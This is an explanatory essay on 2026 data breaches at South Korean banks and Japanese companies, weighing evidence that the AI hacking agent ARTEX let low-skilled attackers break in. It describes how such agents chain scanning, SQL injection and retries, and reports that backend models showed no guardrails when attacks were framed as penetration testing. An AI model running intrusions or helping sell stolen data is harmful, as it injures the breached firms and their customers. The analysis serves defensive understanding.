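# Do the 2026 hacks in Japan and South Korea show that AI lowers the bar for cybercriminals?

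## The attacks and the claim made about them

In late September and October 2026, intruders stole customer records from several South Korean banks and Japanese companies. Investigators found ARTEX, an AI hacking tool from China, on servers that attackers had used against victims in both countries. Security experts told reporters that AI may now let people with little technical skill break into large organisations, and South Korea's president made the claim more strongly. Whether the attacks support it depends on exactly what the experts meant and on facts about the attacker that are only partly public.

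### Basic terms

A bank that does business online runs many programs that anyone on the internet can reach, such as a login page, an enquiry form for loan brokers, and a portal for staff on their phones. Any of them may contain a mistake that lets a stranger read data they should not see. Companies pay specialists to look for such mistakes before criminals find them. This work, called penetration testing, involves attacking a system with its owner's permission, using much the same tools as a criminal would.

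One of the oldest weaknesses is SQL injection. Many websites use the language SQL to query their databases. On a badly written site, an attacker can enter database commands in an input field, such as a search box, and the database returns records that should be private. Security researchers have known about this since the 1990s. Free programs that look for the weakness automatically are much older than today's AI, so a person without AI already has tools to start with.

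Attackers usually run their tools from a rented computer, called the attack server, rather than from their own machine. Investigators can find what attackers leave on it, such as settings, logs or typed instructions, and the main public evidence in this case was found this way.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) chooses an action, runs it with software tools, reads the result and chooses again. A penetration-testing agent plans and runs the steps of an attack. It might scan a website, find an old login page, try a known weakness against it and, if that fails, try something else. ARTEX is a penetration-testing agent developed in China. Its developer released it as open source, so anyone could copy the code.

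### The South Korean banks

An intruder stole the records of about 25,000 Shinhan Bank customers on Wednesday 30 September, and the bank announced the theft the next day. The South Korean news agency Yonhap listed names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loans among the stolen data in *Some 25,000 customers' info leaked from Shinhan Bank* (2026). *Shinhan Bank hit by data breach affecting 25,000 customers* (Lee, 2026) added that 66 of the cases included resident registration numbers, which are South Korea's national identity numbers, and that the intruder bypassed the bank's authentication by an abnormal method.

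Reports linked the attacks to AI from the start. Yonhap's unnamed sources said on 1 October that the hackers, probably overseas, had used advanced AI tools. Experts told the agency that Shinhan did not seem to have been singled out and had probably been hit by random AI-powered attacks on vulnerable platforms. Six days later the American security company CrowdStrike described a targeted campaign against South Korean finance, so at least some of the early account was guesswork.

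Other banks followed within the week. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) listed breaches at KB Kookmin Bank (119 customers), Hana Bank (89), Yegaram Savings Bank and BNK Busan Bank as of 7 October. Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank had noticed attempts but confirmed no leak. Yegaram's breach affected 40,000 people, according to press figures repeated in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). Coker also wrote that the attacker entered one bank through a service where loan brokers check on applications and another through a system that supports employees working on their phones.

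These losses were small by South Korean standards. Lee compared them with the breaches at the streaming service Tving in June 2026, which affected nearly 40 million users, and at the online retailer Coupang in 2025, which affected 33 million. The attacks caused alarm because they hit so many banks in so few days, and because of the suspicion about how the attacker had done it.

On 6 October the Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator, warned customers of the hacked companies to expect phishing and loan scams. Police opened an investigation the same week. *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters report of 9 October carried by Claims Journal, said at least nine banks had been targeted. That count includes banks that had disclosed an attack and banks that only local media had named.

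### The Japanese companies

Japan's disclosures were larger and much more mixed. Sim and Teo (2026), in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, gathered the main ones:

- The brokerage Daiwa Securities lost 220,000 records and the watchmaker Citizen 100,000, both through a break-in at the same IT vendor, Scala Communications.
- IDC Frontier, a cloud and data-centre subsidiary of SoftBank, said on 7 October that ransomware, which locks a network until the victim pays, had cut off services to 495 companies and municipalities. The frozen-food distributor Nissui had to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners.
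- An intrusion at the vendor Arcadia affected nearly 800 entities, among them at least 111 municipalities that use its disaster alerts.
- The largest thefts of consumer data included 22.51 million records at the software firm Sourcenext, 14.64 million at the travel site Skyticket and 11.18 million at Burger King.

Reuters also named the convenience-store chain Lawson as a victim but did not describe what happened there. On 8 October, Japanese ministries and agencies met to discuss the attacks. The next day, Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling party's work on cybersecurity, spoke of a "national cyberspace emergency".

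These incidents happened in the same country and season, but they may not share an attacker or a method. Locking a data centre for ransom is a different crime from copying a shop's customer list, and a thief who gets into one vendor's systems can collect the records of many clients without attacking any of them directly. We can therefore learn very little about how the other attacks were carried out from evidence that somebody used AI against one Japanese website.

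### From server traces to a headline

CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October, tied the bank thefts to servers holding ARTEX and records of sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It also described a possible suspect in China. Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026) noted that the company could not confirm that link.

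By then journalists were already treating the attacks in the two countries as one wave. *Companies in Japan, South Korea hit by major cyberattacks* (Gonzalez, 2026) did so on 8 October and raised the worry that AI was speeding up hacking. The claim took its lasting form a few hours later, on 9 October in Seoul and still 8 October in the United States, in a Reuters report by Kyu-seok Shim, Brenda Goh and Kentaro Okasaka. Claims Journal carried the report as *South Korea, Japan Buffeted By Hacks As AI Lowers Bar For Cybercriminals* (2026). It opens with a wave of attacks that, according to cybersecurity experts, were "highlighting how AI may be lowering the bar for criminals with limited technical skills".

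Two paragraphs later, the reporters wrote that authorities were "still investigating whether and how AI was used in many of the breaches". The body of the article therefore reports a hedged opinion, attributed to experts, about attacks whose methods were in many cases unknown. The headline states that AI "lowers" the bar, without the hedge or the attribution. President Lee Jae Myung had gone further a few days before. Sim and Teo quote his warning that amateur hackers can "use AI to breach systems with ease even without specialised skills".

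A blog post of 19 October, GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ's *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), provided the evidence, beyond timing, that linked the attacks in Japan to those in South Korea. Its title means roughly that AI is confirmed as the source of many of the recent break-ins. The company, known in English as GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, had found ARTEX in use on attack infrastructure aimed at Japanese firms, and inferred that the method used on the Korean banks had come to Japan. It cautioned that it could speak only for what it was able to observe. Eight of the companies it identified as targets had announced leaks in September or October, but the post does not name them, so it is unclear whether Daiwa, SoftBank or Lawson is among them. The next day, the headline of EFE's *Los ciberataques en Japón y Corea del Sur emplearon la misma IA* (2026) made the broader claim that the cyberattacks in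 Japan and South Korea had used the same AI, without limiting the claim to particular attacks.

A later report suggests that beginners are not the only people using ARTEX. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published at the end of October, describes a second user, an espionage group the company calls VAPOR PANDA. The group had used the tool against several high-value targets. Finding ARTEX on a server is good evidence that someone used AI, but poor evidence that the person was a novice.

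### What "lowering the bar" would mean

Researchers who study the misuse of AI call the difference it makes uplift. For a break-in, uplift is the chance that an attacker succeeds with AI, minus the chance that the same person succeeds with the best tools that contain no AI:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success with the best non-AI tools)

Measuring what an AI agent adds requires comparing what the same person can do with and without it. Comparing a novice who has an agent with an expert who lacks one would confuse the tool's effect with the user's skill. The baseline must also include the other tools available to that person. If a free scanner would have found the same hole in the same website, an agent that finds it has added little, even if its logs look impressive.

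Skill uplift lets a person carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't. Scale uplift lets them carry out attacks they were already capable of against more targets, faster or at lower cost. An example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a novice and a veteran each spend a month attacking websites with ordinary tools and another month doing so with an AI agent.

| Invented case | Websites tried | Chance of success at each | Expected break-ins |
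|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, ordinary tools | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Novice, AI agent | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Veteran, ordinary tools | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Veteran, AI agent | 100 | 20% | 20 |

AI raises the novice's chance of breaking into any one website by 19 percentage points, all of which is skill uplift. The veteran's chance at any one website does not change, but he gets ten times as many break-ins because he can try ten times as many sites, which is scale uplift.

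A novice's month with an agent and a veteran's look the same from outside, with a hundred sites attacked, about twenty breached, and an agent's files on the server. To tell the two attackers apart, an investigator has to learn what each could do without the agent. A record of what they did with it is at best indirect evidence of that, but it can still help. For example, asking the model very elementary questions may suggest inexperience.

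The example also shows why the phrase "impossible without AI" can mislead. The veteran didn't need AI to breach any single website, but without it he could try only ten a month, so he could not have breached twenty. With the agent, his chance of breaching twenty in a month is slightly better than even. An expert could therefore truthfully say that his campaign depended on AI, and a reader could easily take this to mean that he didn't know how to hack.

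Coverage of the bank thefts tends to mix claims about the scale of attacks with claims about the skill they require. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, told reporters that AI "allows one human to target many customers in a very short period of time", which is a claim about scale. The phrase "criminals with limited technical skills", in the Reuters article, is about skill. Both kinds of uplift would be bad for banks. Scale uplift lets existing criminals attack more targets, but only skill uplift lowers the bar in the ordinary sense, because it lets people commit crimes they couldn't commit before.

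### The claim in four parts

The experts' claim is easier to hold against evidence when it comes apart into separate statements:

1. The attackers used AI.
2. The attacker had little skill.
3. The attack would have failed without AI.
4. The same holds for many other attackers.

Traces on servers can show that an attacker used AI, and investigators have published such traces for the South Korean campaign and some of the Japanese targets. But they have to establish this separately for each victim, and "used AI" can mean anything from letting an agent choose every step of a break-in to breaking in by hand and then asking a chatbot where to sell the data.

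A low-skilled attacker is someone who could not find and exploit the weakness by hand. Meyers called the bank attacker's capabilities "not terribly sophisticated", which is a weaker claim, because some competent amateurs who fit that description could exploit an old weakness in a neglected website unaided.

In the Reuters article, CrowdStrike judged that the suspect would probably not have managed the campaign without AI assistance. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, but two kinds of evidence bear on that judgment. The first is the kind of weakness the attacker exploited, because if older automated tools find it easily, attackers without AI would often succeed too. The second is controlled testing, in which people of known skill attempt the same attacks with and without AI. Even when an attacker with little skill uses AI and succeeds, AI may not have increased what he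 could do, since a free scanner might have served him as well.

President Lee's remark about amateurs explicitly extends the claim from this campaign to many other attackers. That step turns a crime report into a warning, and it needs evidence from outside the campaign, such as other intrusions, counts of incidents over time, and experiments with more than a handful of people. The bank thefts came to light because they worked, so they cannot show how many other people downloaded the same tool, tried it on a bank and failed.

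## What ARTEX does and what its user must supply

ARTEX does some work that novices could not do themselves and that older tools did not do for them. It also does a lot that free software could do twenty years ago, and it leaves several parts of a data theft to the user.

### Where ARTEX came from

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026, under the open-source AGPL-3.0 licence. The project's page went offline around 8 October, so these details come from the internet-scanning company Censys, as reported in YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as a Chinese engineer.

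AGPL-3.0 lets anyone run, copy and change a program for any purpose, but people who distribute a changed version or offer it as an online service must share their source code. The developer said ARTEX was meant to help organisations test and improve their security, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026). The developer also opposed illegal use and disclaimed responsibility for it.

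ARTEX builds on ScopeSentry, an ordinary scanning platform that the same developer had already released. ScopeSentry maps an organisation's internet-facing systems and checks them for weaknesses. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* quotes Censys describing ARTEX as an "AI agent layer" on top of ScopeSentry. ARTEX imports the web addresses and open services that ScopeSentry has found, and its agents start from those.

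Penetration-testing agents existed before ARTEX. Gelei Deng and colleagues published PentestGPT in 2024. The original version advised a human tester, who ran the commands and reported the results back. The current version runs the tools itself, without a human, according to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026). The Hacker News' *AI-Powered Villager Pen Testing Tool* (2025) reported that another Chinese tool, Villager, was available as a ready-made package by September 2025.

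Attackers seem to have been slow to adopt such agents. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) still described only early experiments, limited by the agents' unreliability and the risk of running them. But by November, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) had listed ten sectors that attackers had targeted with ARTEX since at least August, within weeks of its release.

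On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report on the South Korean banks, the developer announced that ARTEX would get no more updates and would become closed source. This did little to limit the supply, because other programmers had already copied the code, and the FBI also found a paid edition in circulation. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control pages were visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of these pages belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

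### How the agent works

ARTEX contains no AI model of its own. Whoever installs it connects it to a backend model, the language model that makes its decisions. The user then names a target and describes a goal in ordinary language. A language model only reads and writes text, so it needs ARTEX to interact with a website. ARTEX runs each test the model chooses, using an ordinary security tool, and returns the output to the model. The model then decides whether to vary the test, try a different one or go on to the next stage, and the process repeats.

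Suppose a shop asks a tester to find out whether strangers can read its order records. A scan turns up thirty pages, including a login page for a delivery firm that the shop stopped using years ago. The model picks that page because people tend to neglect old ones. The first test produces an error message that reveals which database the shop runs. The model then drops the tests meant for other databases and tries one that suits this one. A competent human tester would reason in much the same way, but the person using the model doesn't need that skill.

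According to *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026), ARTEX divides this work among "planner" and "worker" agents, which break an attack into steps whose success the program can check, pick tools for each stage and report to the user. Because many agents can run at once, one person can attack several organisations at the same time.

Microsoft has published a detailed account of such a loop in a real break-in at an internet provider, where the attacker used CyberStrikeAI, a program similar to ARTEX. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) reports that the operation moved from examining one server to querying subscriber records within seven minutes of the first recorded command. When a probe of a database service failed, the agent changed the probe slightly, allowed more time for an answer and tried again. When the network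 blocked its connection to the outside, it found a route through another of the victim's servers. The seven minutes exclude any preparation before the first recorded command, and a person may have been guiding the operation.

ARTEX similarly sends many kinds of requests in a short time and "retries variations on the same technique" or moves on at machine speed, according to the company's finding quoted by Greig (2026) in *Microsoft*. By default it does nothing to hide this activity. A careful human intruder would be less conspicuous, and the FBI noted that the activity may set off alarms. But the attack can be over before defenders have organised a response.

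### Cheap and open models

ARTEX is only as capable as the model its user connects to it. It works with leading American models such as Claude and GPT, and with cheaper Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. The FBI reported that Chinese models were the most common on the installations that attackers controlled. DeepSeek's low-cost Flash models were by far the most common, and the bank attacker also mainly used one of them.

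The FBI said they are popular because they are capable, cheap, and showed no observable guardrails when the user presented the work as penetration testing. Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. They are hard to apply here because an authorised test and a crime can involve identical steps. The difference is whether the owner gave permission, which the model cannot easily check.

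Some backend models are also open-weight, meaning that their developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately, and no provider can read the requests or close the account. In June, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2, which rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agent work for roughly half the running cost, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Its successor, GLM-5.3, was good enough at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August.

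ARTEX's abilities are harder to judge because two servers running the same copy may differ greatly in ability if they call different models. An old copy can also improve without code changes when its user switches to a better model, so the end of official updates matters less than it would for an ordinary program.

### What the user still brings

A person who wants to steal data with ARTEX has to supply:

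- **An attack server**, usually rented, and enough familiarity with computers to install the program on it.
- **A copy of ARTEX.** Since October this has meant trusting a stranger's copy. One prebuilt version, downloaded about 9,000 times, hid a backdoor that let outsiders take control of the computer running it, YAC News reported.
- **Access to a backend model**, through a paid account or on the user's own hardware.
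- **A target.** The FBI said on 5 December that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup.
- **Instructions.** The bank attacker's server held a Chinese-language document that told a model how to conduct penetration tests, as Coker reported.
- **A way to make money from the data.** The bank attacker asked Claude to help find groups on the messaging service Telegram that trade in Korean data.

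Nothing on this list requires the ability to find and exploit a weakness by hand, because the agent does that. In the bank campaign, the attacker used ARTEX mainly to discover weaknesses and break into particular services. A chatbot can also help with most of the remaining tasks, as the search for buyers shows.

Experience probably still helps, though, so the program may do more for an expert than for a beginner. Someone who knows which systems banks tend to neglect can choose better targets, give the agent better instructions, and recognise when its approach won't work.

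The agent also does little to protect its user from investigators. In *ARTEX*, Lake (2026) counted 1,465 computers whose ARTEX control pages were open to the internet, which the program does not normally need. TechRadar reported that one operator had exposed an entire home directory, including a history of typed commands. Such mistakes suggest carelessness about running a server, but they are weaker evidence about hacking skill, since people who are good at breaking into computers can be bad at securing their own.

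### What attackers could already automate

Microsoft's researchers wrote that ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques" and relies on existing tools. Le Fil IA's *Microsoft détaille comment des hackers soutenus par des États utilisent le framework* (2026), an AI-written summary published without human review, names three of them: Nmap, Metasploit and sqlmap. All three are free. Nmap, released in 1997, finds the computers and services on a network. Metasploit, released in 2003, provides ready-made attacks on known weaknesses, and sqlmap, released in 2006, automates SQL injection.

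A vulnerability scanner sends a fixed test for each known weakness on a list and checks whether the reply matches what a vulnerable system would send. This works well on common software that nobody has updated, but badly on mistakes specific to one website. For example, if a shop shows one customer another customer's orders, the scanner may miss the fault because detecting it requires knowing whose orders they are.

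Tools for SQL injection do more on their own. The user points one at an input field, and it tries many variations, identifies the type of database behind the page and copies the records. It adapts to the replies it gets, but only by rules that its programmers wrote in advance. In the 1990s people were already calling those who used such tools without understanding them "script kiddies". So before language models existed, a person with little skill could steal a database if the site had an SQL injection flaw that the tool's standard methods could exploit.

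When those methods failed, a person had to take over. Professional testers relied on "manual coordination, and documented runbooks" to move between specialised tools, according to *PentAGI*, a Help Net Security article about another agent that automates the whole process.

| Task | Before language models | With an agent such as ARTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a company's websites and services | Automatic | Automatic, often with the same tools |
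| Testing for known weaknesses | Automatic | Automatic, and the model chooses the tests |
| Stealing data by SQL injection | Largely automatic once a person has found a promising input field | The model also looks for the field and can change approach after a failure |
| Interpreting an unexpected reply | A person | The model |
| Combining several findings into a break-in | A person, or a script for combinations its author foresaw | The model |
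| Working on a site in a foreign language | A person with translation software | The model |
| Choosing victims and selling the data | A person | A person, with advice from a chatbot if wanted |

The biggest change is how the software handles unexpected replies. A conventional tool that receives an unfamiliar error message ignores it or stops. A language model can often interpret the message and choose the next test accordingly. It will sometimes be wrong, but that matters little when the agent can try again a few seconds later.

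A closely related ability is chaining, which means using the result of one step in another. A password left in a forgotten file is useless until someone tries it on a login page found earlier, and a tool that only looks for passwords won't try it. Programmers could always write scripts to join particular steps, but each script covered only the combinations its author had in mind, whereas an agent can put together a sequence for the particular site it is working on.

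The model's ability to read Korean is probably a smaller gain. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the bank attacker speaks Chinese, and his victims' websites and staff systems served Korean users. A model can read a Korean form or error message in the middle of an attack without anyone copying it into a translator. This mostly saves time, since he could already have translated the page with free software.

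A fair baseline for judging how much ARTEX helps novices is therefore a novice with a scanner, an SQL injection tool, a library of ready-made attacks, a translator and the patience to follow online tutorials. The FBI wrote that ARTEX enables people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against many targets. That is plausible given what the agent does, but the FBI's alert draws mostly on companies' reports of intrusions, which cannot show how the same people would have done with the older tools. For groups that could already hack, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes the benefit as helping them "accelerate their existing workflows".

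How much the agent helps a novice depends heavily on the weakness in the site he attacks. If a neglected website has an SQL injection hole that a standard tool can exploit, the agent saves him the few days a patient beginner may need to find the right page and learn the tool. If the way in requires noticing that a page shows the wrong person's data, or combining two minor faults, the older tools would probably have left him stuck, so the agent clearly gives him an ability he lacked rather than just saving him time.

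## Evidence from the attacker's servers in the South Korean bank hacks

Most of what the public knows about how the bank attacker used AI comes from files he left open to the internet on two servers. CrowdStrike found the files and described them in its 7 October report. They are strong evidence that he used AI agents against South Korean banks, but much weaker evidence about what he could have done without an agent, partly because the conversations that reporters have described are about selling data and writing a CV.

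### From one address to two servers

Websites usually log each visitor's IP address, the number they use to send replies to that visitor. If several banks find the same address in their logs within a few days, the same server has probably attacked them all. CrowdStrike linked the attacks in its report to one IP address, according to Coker.

Park Sang-won, head of South Korea's Financial Security Institute, told reporters on 4 October that the attacks on banks had come from almost identical IP addresses (*금융사 해킹 사고 "AI 활용 추정⋯은행권 공격 IP 거의 동일"*, 2026). If these include the address CrowdStrike studied, the banks' logs support the first step in the company's reasoning.

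The server at the address CrowdStrike identified was running a copy of ARTEX. Yonhap had earlier reported that a server used in the attacks displayed a web page whose title included a Chinese phrase associated with ARTEX. The server CrowdStrike identified also had an open directory, a folder whose contents any visitor can list and download. CrowdStrike found the Chinese-language document with instructions for penetration testing in that directory. The instructions were meant for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers.

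The same document contained a second address, in Hong Kong, and that server also had open directories. They held histories of Claude Code sessions, ARTEX settings, and memory files, in which Claude Code keeps notes for later sessions. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), CrowdStrike concluded that the Hong Kong server was the attacker's main base and that he had probably attacked the banks from the first server.

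The targets in the session records overlap with the institutions that earlier news reports had named as victims. This overlap allowed a high-confidence link between the records and the breaches, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which summarises an article from the security site BleepingComputer. The server's address alone could mislead, because attackers sometimes share servers and rented ones change hands, so the person running ARTEX on this one might have had nothing to do with the thefts. But an unrelated user would be unlikely to have targeted the same Korean banks.

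It is less clear that one person did everything, since two people sharing a server and an account could leave much the same files. CrowdStrike refers to a single attacker, which is the simplest reading, and the rest of this section does the same.

### Who the attacker might be

CrowdStrike has not attributed the campaign to any group it has named, but it has "moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money. CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers told the Korean journalist 방 (2026), in *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개 에이전트 추적"*, that moderate confidence means a probability of 50% or more. He said he prefers the phrase to a number because figures can cause confusion.

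The company gave two reasons for its assessment, that ARTEX comes from China and that the attacker wrote prompts in Chinese. The prompts are the better evidence because anyone could download ARTEX. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, also told Lee that a Chinese-language tool was no reason to assume that China was behind the attacks. Neither reason suggests a financial motive. The evidence for that is the attacker's questions about where to sell Korean data.

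In a different conversation, a user on the Hong Kong server asked Claude to write a CV for a security researcher and supplied an age of 26, a university, a home in Guangdong province and contact details. CrowdStrike thought these details probably belonged to the attacker but said the evidence was circumstantial and did not establish his identity. The user had earlier given a birth date in 2007, which would make him 19 at most. Reuters called a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter.

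News coverage soon sounded more certain than this. The first version of Reuters' story, carried in AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), said the suspect "may be" a 26-year-old in Guangdong. The version Claims Journal carried a day later said he "was likely" one. Both relied on the same CrowdStrike report. Stanciuc noted that, as of 8 October, South Korean authorities had not identified anyone.

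If investigators confirmed the attacker's identity, they could better judge the person's skill by looking at their education and past work. For now, the CV is very weak evidence, because people exaggerate on CVs and this one has a contradiction in its most basic facts.

### Which model did the hacking

The records point mainly to DeepSeek as the model used in the bank hacks. Many reports said that the attacker used ARTEX and Claude, which could give the impression that Claude broke into the banks. CrowdStrike found that ARTEX's primary backend was DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and that the attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 "for additional Claude Code sessions".

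That phrase makes sense only if we distinguish Claude Code from Claude. Claude Code is a program that runs on the user's computer, where it can read files and execute commands. Like ARTEX, it contains no model and sends its requests to one over the internet. That model is normally Claude, but a user can change the settings to send requests to another company's model. The program still saves the conversation as a Claude Code session, even if Claude wasn't used.

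So at least some of the attacker's Claude Code sessions ran on GLM or Grok. Bot Mutiny pointed out that BleepingComputer did not report which model powered the others. CrowdStrike said that the attacker asked "Claude" about selling data and the CV. This may mean Anthropic's model answered him, or only that he typed the questions into Claude Code.

A smaller uncertainty is which model the attacker actually used. ARTEX's settings show which one he asked for, and he probably got it. But CrowdStrike thought he had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, a business that forwards customers' requests to the companies that run the models, and customers have to trust that a reseller really uses the model it advertises.

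The attacker apparently meant to use Claude Code for attacks as well as minor tasks, because the Chinese testing instructions were in a Claude Code document. Any of the models he connected to it could have helped, so DeepSeek may not have done all the hacking.

Anthropic could clear up part of this by checking whether its model received the requests, but it did not respond to Reuters' questions. Even a full answer might cover only some of the sessions. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) describes a monitoring service that Anthropic offers to organisations. The service gives them transcripts of Claude Code sessions but does not capture activity by other companies' models.

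The attacker's main model was cheap, which is the most important point for the claim about cybercriminals. He did not need privileged access to a leading laboratory's best system to get whatever help he got from ARTEX. Stricter safeguards on Claude alone would probably not have stopped him, because he already had three other models.

### The attack stage by stage

The attacker's preparations took some work. He controlled two servers, one of them running ARTEX, and had a connection to a model and a set of testing instructions. If he wrote the instructions himself, he knew something about how professional testers work. But he may have copied them from another user or asked a model to draft them, and which of these he did is unclear from the public accounts. An agent such as Claude Code can also install software on a server, so a working copy of ARTEX does not prove that he knew how to set it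 up.

Antipov (2026), in *Нейросети научились взламывать банки?*, observed that a human set the goals, worked with Claude Code and managed the servers. We don't know how the attacker settled on South Korean finance or whether he picked each bank himself. He could have typed in a list of addresses. If he instead asked a model to find financial companies with neglected websites, AI had a larger part in the planning.

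The AI's role is clearest in the search for weaknesses and the break-ins, the attacker's main uses of ARTEX. Meyers told Moon (2026), in an interview for *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, that AI had done work that people previously had to do by hand. The article gives the search for website vulnerabilities and SQL injection as examples. Meyers's team had read the session records, so his account is better evidence than a guess based on the speed of the attacks.

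The server evidence still doesn't show how closely the attacker directed the agent. He may have named a bank, asked for a way in and left the agent to work alone until it had customer records. In that case, the agent supplied nearly all the skill. But he would have supplied much of it himself if he read the output as the agent worked, noticed a promising page it had passed over and told it what kind of fault to look for. Either way, the servers would contain an ARTEX installation, a session history and a stolen database. Antipov similarly wrote that the logs show active use of AI but do not prove that ARTEX carried out every stage of every break-in by itself.

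We know even less about how the records left the banks. The agent may have copied them automatically, or the attacker may have taken over once inside. This gap matters less than the previous one because older tools could also copy the records.

In the last stage, the attacker asked the model where he could sell the data. According to Bot Mutiny, the records showed no specific plan for profiting from the theft. Reporters have described his questions but not the model's replies, so it is unclear whether the model helped him or refused. It is also unclear whether he sold anything.

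The evidence of AI use is strongest for the stage that normally requires the most technical skill, but it is unclear what the attacker contributed to that stage.

### What the attacker broke into

The two entry points CrowdStrike described, the loan brokers' enquiry service and the employees' mobile system, lay outside the core banking systems that hold accounts and move money. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told Lee that banks protect these supporting networks less well, and that the intruders got only some of the banks' information because they entered indirectly.

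Regulators examined a wider set of breaches and on 4 October sorted them into three types, which 도 listed:

- Some enquiry services displayed loan applications or details of company representatives without first checking who was asking.
- Some work-support systems for bankers did not properly restrict which mobile devices could connect, or had faults in their web pages that nobody had fixed.
- On some company websites, intruders exploited a publicly known weakness, installed malicious software and stole log files that contained customer information.

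These are all old kinds of mistake, but with older tools some would have been harder for a beginner to exploit than others. Ready-made attacks exist for many publicly known weaknesses, so a novice might have managed the third type with free software. A missing identity check is often simple to exploit once somebody has noticed it, but conventional scanners tend to miss it. An AI agent that can recognize a loan application has a real advantage in finding that kind of fault. The broker service is therefore a better candidate for skill uplift than a website that lacked a security update.

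SQL injection falls between the two, since the older tools work well on some sites and fail on others. Neither Meyers nor the regulators have said publicly which bank had this weakness or how hard it was to find, so we can't tell whether the agent gave the attacker a new ability or just saved him some reading.

The official count of victims grew quickly. On 6 October, Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported that breaches at seven or more institutions had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. On 14 October, the Financial Services Commission put the total at 16 companies and about 100,000 records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The victims now included savings banks, credit finance companies, electronic payment providers and cryptocurrency businesses.

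Several of the break-ins at the 16 victims yielded very little. Shinhan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank account for roughly two-thirds of the affected customers, while KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank had only 208 between them.

도 reported in *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검* (2026) that by 14 October regulators had found no leak of account or card numbers that would directly allow fraudulent payments. BleepingComputer had earlier cited local reports that the 119 customers of KB Kookmin lost credit card information. Both accounts could be right, because that information may not have included card numbers.

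The regulators also checked security at all 555 financial companies and found shortcomings at 130. Common problems were missing security updates, poorly managed systems that their makers no longer supported, and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. These results do not show how the attacker entered any particular bank, but they suggest that South Korean finance had many easy targets.

### Which thefts belong to this attacker

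The person behind the two servers may not have stolen all 100,000 records. CrowdStrike said that the number of organisations he had breached was unconfirmed, and on 14 October regulators were still investigating whether the incidents had a common attacker and whether the attackers had used AI. The headline of Park's article that day nevertheless called the attacks "AI-driven".

Shinhan is probably the best match for the first entry point in CrowdStrike's report. The newspaper Segye Ilbo's *AI로 무장한 해커 금융권 공격* (2026) reported that the intruder there bypassed the identity check in a service for loan brokers, which closely resembles CrowdStrike's description. Hana's breach involved a sales-support system, so it may be the second. CrowdStrike does not name the bank in either case.

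It is less clear whether the largest theft, from Yegaram, was part of the same campaign. Coker listed it among the campaign's results but took the figure from a newspaper rather than from CrowdStrike. Park Sang-won had said that the attacks on savings banks came from somewhat different addresses than those on the commercial banks. He said the methods were similar but the attacker might not be the same.

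| Company | People affected | Public evidence linking it to the two servers |
|---|---|---|
| Shinhan Bank | About 25,000 | Good: almost the same addresses as other banks, and a matching entry point |
| Hana Bank | 89 | Fairly good: almost the same addresses, and a similar entry point |
| KB Kookmin Bank | 119 | Moderate: almost the same addresses |
| Yegaram Savings Bank | About 40,000 | Weak: similar methods, but savings banks saw different addresses |
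| The other 12 companies | Roughly 35,000 in total | Moderate for BNK Busan Bank because of the addresses, and little or none for the rest |

Similar methods are less useful than usual for identifying an attacker when many people can run the same agent. Two strangers who each connect ARTEX to DeepSeek and target a Korean lender may send much the same requests, because the program and the model choose the tests. CrowdStrike found that the espionage group VAPOR PANDA also combined ARTEX with DeepSeek, so that pairing does not identify the bank attacker.

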